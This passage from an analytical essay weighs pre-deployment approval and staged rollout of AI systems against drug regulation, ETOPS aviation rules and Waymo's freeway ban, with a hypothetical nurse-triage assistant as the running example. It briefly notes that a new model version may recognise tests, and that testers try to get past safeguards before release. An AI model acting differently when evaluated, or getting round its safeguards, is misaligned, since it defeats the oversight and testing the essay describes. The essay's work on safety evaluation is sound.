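These figures also fit the simple model. *L* is the harm from a bad drug divided by the benefit of a good one, which is about 0.1 for pancreatic cancer (0.07/0.71) and 1.4 for prostate cancer (0.07/0.05). A regulator should therefore approve a pancreatic cancer drug if it is more than 9% likely to work, but a prostate cancer drug only if it is more than 58% likely to work.

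The study also accounts for the harm of delay, since every extra patient in a trial postpones an effective drug for everyone else. The best trial is smaller for pancreatic cancer (1,027 patients in each group) than for prostate cancer (2,414), partly because fewer people have pancreatic cancer. A looser limit still keeps out many bad drugs. If half of all candidate drugs work, as the study assumes, nearly four in five of the pancreatic cancer drugs that passed would work.

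The results depend on rough averages. Montazerhodjat and Lo use one figure for the side effects of every drug and one for the severity of each disease. A single limit for prostate cancer would therefore apply both to the many men who live for years with tumours that do them little harm and to men whose cancer has spread, who may be as desperate for a new drug as patients with pancreatic cancer.

The FDA has moved towards part of this approach. It published guidance on Bayesian methods for medical device trials in 2010, and Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) describes its recent decision to offer the same for drugs. These methods estimate the probability that a treatment works, but somebody still has to decide how high a probability is enough.

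Unlike aviation's assurance levels, the drug study's thresholds also reflect the harm of going without treatment. Considering the harm of going without an AI system can justify different decisions about the same system in different places. A health line whose callers reach a nurse within two minutes can wait for better evidence about the assistant, but waiting would do much more harm in a region where nobody answers calls at night.

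### What the model leaves out

In the model, a gain in one year can offset a loss from the year before. That is reasonable for money or waiting times, but not for a harm that continues after the system is gone, such as criminals' continued use of a stolen AI model.

It also assumes that the health line has to choose between launching now and waiting. If the managers could withdraw the assistant easily, they could launch it after the weak test and run the better test a year later. When *L* is 4, this would yield 0.32 in the first year and 0.64 in each later year, which is always better than waiting. But people don't always withdraw a system when they should, as the second 737 MAX crash showed.

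The assistant could do more good than harm overall and still leave some callers worse off. It might save thousands of people with minor complaints a long wait, but miss emergencies mostly among callers whose accents it often misunderstands, who would be safer with a nurse. The health line should therefore check the result for each group it can identify, and keep the nurse for any group that is worse off with the assistant.

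People will also dispute the 80% chance that the assistant is good. Suppose a critic puts it at 50%. If the assistant passes, the critic's estimate rises to 64% with the weak test and 90% with the better one. When *L* is 4, deployment requires an 80% chance, so the critic and the managers will disagree about deploying after the weak test but agree after the better one.

Finally, the quality of the systems is fixed in the model, but a gate may change it. If the gate led developers to take more care, and 90% of systems were good instead of 80%, the weak test would be worth 0.61 a year when *L* is 4, almost as much as switching to the better test. Nobody knows whether an AI gate would have such a large effect, but the possibility is a large part of the case for having one.

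### Would an FDA for AI work?

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying a process for releasing AI models after developers had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). President Trump then postponed an order on pre-release model reviews about three hours before he was due to sign it, according to Lawfare. The White House released a version of the order on June 2.

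The order made the reviews voluntary. A writer for Just Security who favours compulsory reviews argues that the order still created a government benchmark for telling when a model's hacking abilities have become dangerous, which is part of what compulsory reviews would require.

Critics had opposed the idea for years, including Thierer and Chilson in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023). The 2026 post adds that countless safe uses of AI models would have to wait for approval, and that licensing software that produces speech could violate the US Constitution.

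Carpenter and Ezell define an approval regime as mandatory testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. They are neither for nor against approval in principle. They identify the conditions that make it work for drugs and doubt that the most capable general-purpose models meet those conditions yet. The table adds the triage assistant for comparison.

| Condition | New drug | Triage assistant | General-purpose model |
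|---|---|---|---|
| A product with clear limits | A specific molecule | A specific version, with its instructions and safeguards | Other companies can retrain it or add tools |
| Harms that testers can look for | Liver damage, for example, which doctors have studied for decades | Missed emergencies and needless ambulances | Some harms that nobody has yet imagined |
| Tests the regulator can see | Companies register their trials | The health line can require access to the tests of its service | Developers control most of the information |
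| A way to stop unapproved use | Doctors, insurers and police all help | The health line can refuse to buy it | Developers may work in secret or abroad |

An approval regime suits the assistant much better than the model inside it. In the United States, the FDA could be the approving body, since the exemption for clinicians' software wouldn't apply to the assistant.

A gate is hardest to design for the most capable models, which could also do the most harm. Suppose a bad model would do 1,000 times as much harm as a good one does good. Someone who thinks the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad would deploy it after it passed the weak test, but someone who puts the chance at 1 in 100 wouldn't deploy it even after it passed the better test. With stakes this high, the decision depends mainly on what people believed before the test, so a slightly better test won't settle their disagreement.

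The history of drug regulation complicates the claim that requiring evaluation before deployment produces good evaluation methods. Carpenter and Ezell recount that the first general US drug law, in 1906, let the government act only against medicines already on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and began requiring proof that they worked in 1962. Over those decades, regulators drew on advances in pharmacology and statistics, and on clinical trials in cancer research. The requirements gave companies a reason to use good methods, but other people developed many of those methods.

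This history also shows that regulators can set up a gate before the methods are mature and ask for more as the methods improve. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a gradual approach may be too slow if the worst harm comes early and is hard to recover from.

An informal gate on deployment can have most of the drawbacks of a formal one without its safeguards. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, when Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't enforce such a rule, so it shut the models down. Fable returned weeks later with new restrictions, but nobody had published a standard for what had made it too dangerous or what would make it safe enough.

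The Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval but considers this arrangement worse in some ways, because a formal agency has to give reasons that companies can challenge. This is a strong objection even if the White House was right to worry about the models, because outsiders can't estimate how often a test blocks safe models or lets dangerous ones through if the government doesn't reveal it.

According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), senators were negotiating a bill in September 2026 that would give the government formal power to block the release of some of the most capable models and let companies appeal to a federal court. They hadn't published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

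### Making the wait shorter

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that slowing change can give people time to shape a technology's effects. They object when protecting existing arrangements becomes a goal in itself, and cite resistance to driverless cars that are safer than human drivers. They also discuss clinical trials as an obstacle to new drugs. Some people predict that AI will soon cure most diseases, and others reply that trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the next question should be how to test drugs faster without defeating the purpose of testing.

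They also want society to become more resilient to failures and misuse that testing doesn't prevent. Faster testing would shorten the wait in the decision model, and resilience would lower *L*. Both would reduce the conflict between safety and speed, but their article launches a research organisation and doesn't say which systems should wait while that work is under way.

The health line can do some of this itself. Suppose *L* is 9, so a pass on the weak test isn't enough. The managers could have a nurse ring back everyone the assistant told to stay at home, early enough to send help to anyone who has got worse. If this halved the harm from a bad assistant, *L* would fall to 4.5 and the required probability from 90% to about 82%. The 88% from passing the weak test would then be enough, as long as the health line had checked that the calls halve the harm.

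## Deploying in steps while methods are incomplete

The health line's managers can also limit the harm from a bad assistant by starting small. In *staged deployment*, an organisation first gives a system few users, a narrow task or little authority, and then widens its use in steps. Before starting, the organisation decides what evidence from each step will permit the next and what will force it to go back. It monitors the system throughout and tests it again after changes.

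Managers who set the conditions later may bend them to fit the result. Someone who has already announced a launch in a second city will be tempted to treat a missed stroke as a one-off. For the triage assistant, the plan might look like this:

| Step | What the assistant does | Evidence needed for the next step | What forces a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listens while nurses advise callers, and records what it would have said | 3,000 emergency calls without a missed emergency | Nothing, since no caller hears its advice |
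| 2 | Talks to adult callers while a nurse listens and decides | Nurses catch nine in ten planted errors, and staff can find out what happened to callers who stayed at home | A missed emergency that gets past the nurse |
| 3 | Advises adults by itself, and a nurse rings back everyone it told to stay at home | 30,000 emergency calls without a missed emergency | Two missed emergencies within 30 days |

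The nurse still asks the questions in step 1, so a clean record there doesn't show that the assistant would ask the right ones. Step 2 has to test that. The FAA plans to introduce machine learning in a similar way, starting with functions whose failure would do little harm.

### Two engines over the ocean

An airliner with two engines can fly on one, but it has to reach an airport before the other fails. From 1953, US rules required such aircraft to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at one-engine speed. As engines became more reliable, the FAA relaxed the limit under a scheme called ETOPS, originally short for extended twin-engine operations. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) lists the early steps: 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988.

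Under the 1988 guidance, the FAA approved both the aircraft and the airline. Each combination of aircraft and engine normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service worldwide before the FAA would assess it. Its engines could shut down in flight no more than about once per 20,000 engine-hours for 120-minute routes, and once per 50,000 for 180-minute routes. An airline needed a year's experience with the aircraft before it could fly 120-minute routes, and another year on those routes before it could fly 180-minute ones.

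The disaster that mattered, the loss of both engines, is far too rare to test for directly. But pilots can usually land safely after losing one engine, so the FAA could count single shutdowns and investigate their causes. Engines at the looser limit would shut down about 12 times in 250,000 hours.

A simple calculation shows how the steps fit together. Suppose a flight lasts ten hours and engines fail independently. At the looser limit, the chance that one engine fails and the other fails within the next two hours is

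(2 × 10 × 0.00005) × (2 × 0.00005) = 1 in 10 million.

At the stricter limit, with three hours to reach an airport, it is

(2 × 10 × 0.00002) × (3 × 0.00002) = 2.4 in 100 million.

The aircraft could fly farther from an airport, but the risk was only about a quarter as high.

Airlines can also lose some of this freedom. Under the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), an airline tracks its engine shutdown rate over the past 12 months. If the rate passes the limit for its routes, the airline must look for a common cause and report its findings within 30 days. An airline doesn't lose its approval for a high rate alone, partly because one shutdown can push a small fleet over the limit. For example, one shutdown in a fleet that flies 10,000 engine-hours a year gives a rate of 0.1 per 1,000 engine-hours, twice the looser limit. But if the airline's maintenance or procedures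 are to blame, the FAA may reduce how far it can fly from an airport. If the design is at fault, the FAA can withdraw the aircraft's approval.

Airlines made fewer than 1,000 of these flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. The FAA gives its own requirements much of the credit, though engines would probably have improved anyway.

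The experience also led to better tests. Starting with the Boeing 777, manufacturers could get approval without years of service if they put a new aircraft through demanding ground and flight tests and showed that it was free of the design flaws that had caused trouble in earlier ones. Regulators knew which flaws to look for because airlines had spent years reporting and investigating shutdowns.

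My calculation assumed that engines fail independently, but in 2018 this turned out to be false for some Boeing 787s. Rolls-Royce had found that some compressor blades in its Trent 1000 engines vibrated at high thrust, which could crack and eventually break them. When one engine fails, pilots run the other at high thrust, possibly for hours, so the first failure made a second more likely. The shutdown rate in normal flight is a poor measure of this danger, because engines rarely work that hard for so long. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) restricted the affected aircraft immediately. According to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018), their limit fell from 330 minutes to 140, so airlines could still use them on routes closer to airports.

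### Waymo and the closed freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, also expands in steps. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes trials on closed courses followed by phased testing on public roads. Waymo began with city streets and added freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles with no one at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities (about three instead of about 58), and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off. Waymo counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

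Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used police crash reports and state mileage data to find comparable human drivers for an earlier Waymo study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. The data covered the same types of vehicle and road in the same places.

An independent study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 also favours Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate in Austin, one of the four cities studied, a result the overall average doesn't show.

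On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo said the construction zone incident involved no injuries or collision. It then paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other cities where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets.

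Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over the same problem. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo's June recall filing described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. The company resumed service later in the year, and the problem came back.

A good crash record couldn't rule this out, because a car that enters a construction zone without hitting anything doesn't add to the crash count. The comparison may also have covered the wrong roads. When it ran through December 2025, Waymo used human crash rates for surface streets, which exclude freeways.

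Even on freeways, closures are so rare that they barely affect an average. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets an active closure once in 50,000 freeway miles and drives into one closure in 50, or one every 2.5 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it drives into fewer than one in 50, the car would have to handle about 150 closures without a mistake, which would take about 7.5 million miles of ordinary freeway driving. Waymo could instead set up 150 varied closures on a test track. It should also test the software from early November on them, because if that version passes too, passing doesn't show that the problem is fixed.

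*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* proposes that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" stating what a claim is about, what counts as a failure, how many chances to fail there were, and under what conditions. For construction zones, evaluators would count closures rather than miles. The DMV says it will lift the ban once Waymo shows it has corrected the problem, and Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

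*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts the ban with the company's safety record. If Waymo's cars are also safer than people on freeways, the ban may cause some crashes by sending passengers back to human drivers. But showing that they are safer there requires evidence from freeways, and the DMV took away only the part of Waymo's permission that the incidents had called into question.

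### How long a failure goes unnoticed

Monitoring works only if failures turn up and somebody notices them. Suppose the health line has reached step 3 and now covers a larger area, so the assistant handles 100 emergency calls a day. If it misses 1 emergency in 1,000, ten times the permitted rate, the chance of at least one miss in 30 days is

1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 95%.

On average, it will miss three emergencies in that time.

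If staff notice only one miss in ten, they will notice one miss in every 10,000 emergency calls. To have a 95% chance of noticing at least one, they will need 30,000 calls, which takes 300 days. By then, the assistant will have missed about 30 emergencies.

With ten emergency calls a day instead of 100, reaching the same 95% chance would take ten times as long, but the assistant would still have missed about 30 emergencies by then. So starting small doesn't by itself reduce the number of people harmed before anyone notices. It does help when reports of missed emergencies are delayed. If hospital records take 30 days to reach the health line, the assistant will miss about three more emergencies during that time at 100 calls a day, and about 30 more at 1,000.

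The health line also has to decide how many misses should end a step, and the plan sets the limit at two in 30 days. If staff notice every miss, an assistant that misses 1 in 1,000 has an 80% chance of reaching that limit in any 30-day period, while one that misses 1 in 10,000 has about a 4% chance. If a single miss were enough, the chances would be 95% and 26%, and the health line would often withdraw an assistant that narrowly meets its standard. The health line could investigate the first miss before deciding whether to go back, as the FAA does with airlines.

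No limit works well if staff overlook most misses. If they notice one in ten, the assistant that misses 1 in 1,000 has only a 4% chance of reaching the limit, the same chance the much safer assistant had when staff noticed every miss. Step 3 therefore requires ringing back everyone who stayed at home, and the health line should return to step 2 if the calls stop.

### When the model changes

Evidence from earlier steps may not apply after an update, because the new version may have faults that the old one didn't. The FAA notes that assessing each new version of a learned system limits how often developers can release one. Airlines likewise have to submit substantial changes to their ETOPS procedures for review.

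In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can ask the FDA to approve certain changes in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. Congress gave the agency this power in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its advice for AI devices two years later in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. The maker describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release an update without applying again if the update stays within the plan and passes the agreed tests. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

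This suits a change such as retraining an eye-disease detector to work with another camera, because the task stays the same and the maker can keep the pass marks. It suits a new language model less well, because the new model may ask different questions, interrupt more often or recognise tests that the old one didn't, and nobody can list all such differences beforehand. The safest plan for the triage assistant would be to go back to step 1 with each new model while the old one keeps taking calls.

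Frequent updates could therefore keep the health line from ever finishing step 3. If the developer replaces the model every 90 days, each version handles about 9,000 emergency calls. By the zero-failure bound, a perfect record over that many calls only rules out a failure rate above about 1 in 3,000. The health line needs 300 days with one version, so before signing the contract, it should get the developer to agree to keep that version available for that long.

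### Choosing the first users

An organisation can also limit who uses a system. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. These organisations were to use it to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. This gave them a chance to repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

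Outsiders disagreed about how large the danger was. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos had made a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but showed no clear practical gain in finding them. On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

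A restricted release of this kind can show how much a model helps defenders. It provides little evidence about misuse by the public, because security teams protecting their own software have no reason to attack anyone else's. Before the wider release, a developer needs other evidence, such as the results of skilled testers trying to get past the safeguards.

The developer also has to be able to reverse a deployment step. Anthropic could shut down its models after the White House imposed export controls because the company still controlled access to them.

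### Where small steps don't help

ETOPS worked because an engine could fail without killing anyone. Waymo's construction incidents also served as a warning and did little harm. Some dangers may come without such a warning. If an AI model helped one of its first hundred users make a biological weapon, even the smallest deployment could lead to disaster. The developer of such a system must either have the evidence before anyone uses it or remove the dangerous ability.

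Harm can also appear too late for a gradual rollout to catch it. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriage. Researchers didn't link it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters until 1971. A trial that followed mothers only until they gave birth would have missed this, even if its organisers had counted miscarriages carefully and expanded the trial gradually. Each step should last at least as long as the harm takes to appear, but that isn't practical if the delay is twenty years.

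People may also come to depend on a system so much that they can't go back. If the health line lets half its nurses go during step 3, it can't return to step 2 when the assistant misses two emergencies. The FAA recognised a similar risk with ETOPS. It mostly grants permission to fly more than 180 minutes from an airport only for particular regions, partly because a general permission might encourage governments to close remote airports that aircraft need in an emergency. The health line could commit to keeping enough nurses to take over all calls within a day, and to practising the takeover. That would use up some of the money the assistant saves, but without it the health line might be unable to step back when its plan requires it.

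### Consent

Even a well-planned step exposes people to a system whose risks nobody fully knows. Unlike Waymo's passengers, the workers behind the barriers on Route 101 didn't choose to share the road with its cars, and no company could ask every worker and driver for permission. A public authority has to decide for them, which is a reason for the DMV, and not only Waymo, to set the conditions for returning to freeways.

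A recorded message could tell callers to the health line that an AI system will answer and offer them a nurse instead. But a caller with chest pain has no real alternative if the nurse has a 40-minute queue, and someone who is confused or struggling to breathe can't weigh the risks.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty with unconscious patients. US rules allow some emergency research without consent, but researchers have to consult the community, publicise the study beforehand and have an independent committee watch the results. Existing treatments must also be unproven or unsatisfactory, and patients must stand to benefit. A company that introduces a product in steps often doesn't have to follow these rules, though it too is learning from the people it exposes. The health line could adopt them and have a committee with no stake in the launch decide when to move between steps.

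Letting callers choose between the assistant and a nurse also affects the evidence. If older callers mostly ask for the nurse, a clean record at one step is little evidence of how the assistant would handle them. In that case, the health line shouldn't remove the choice at the next step until it has tested the assistant with older volunteers.
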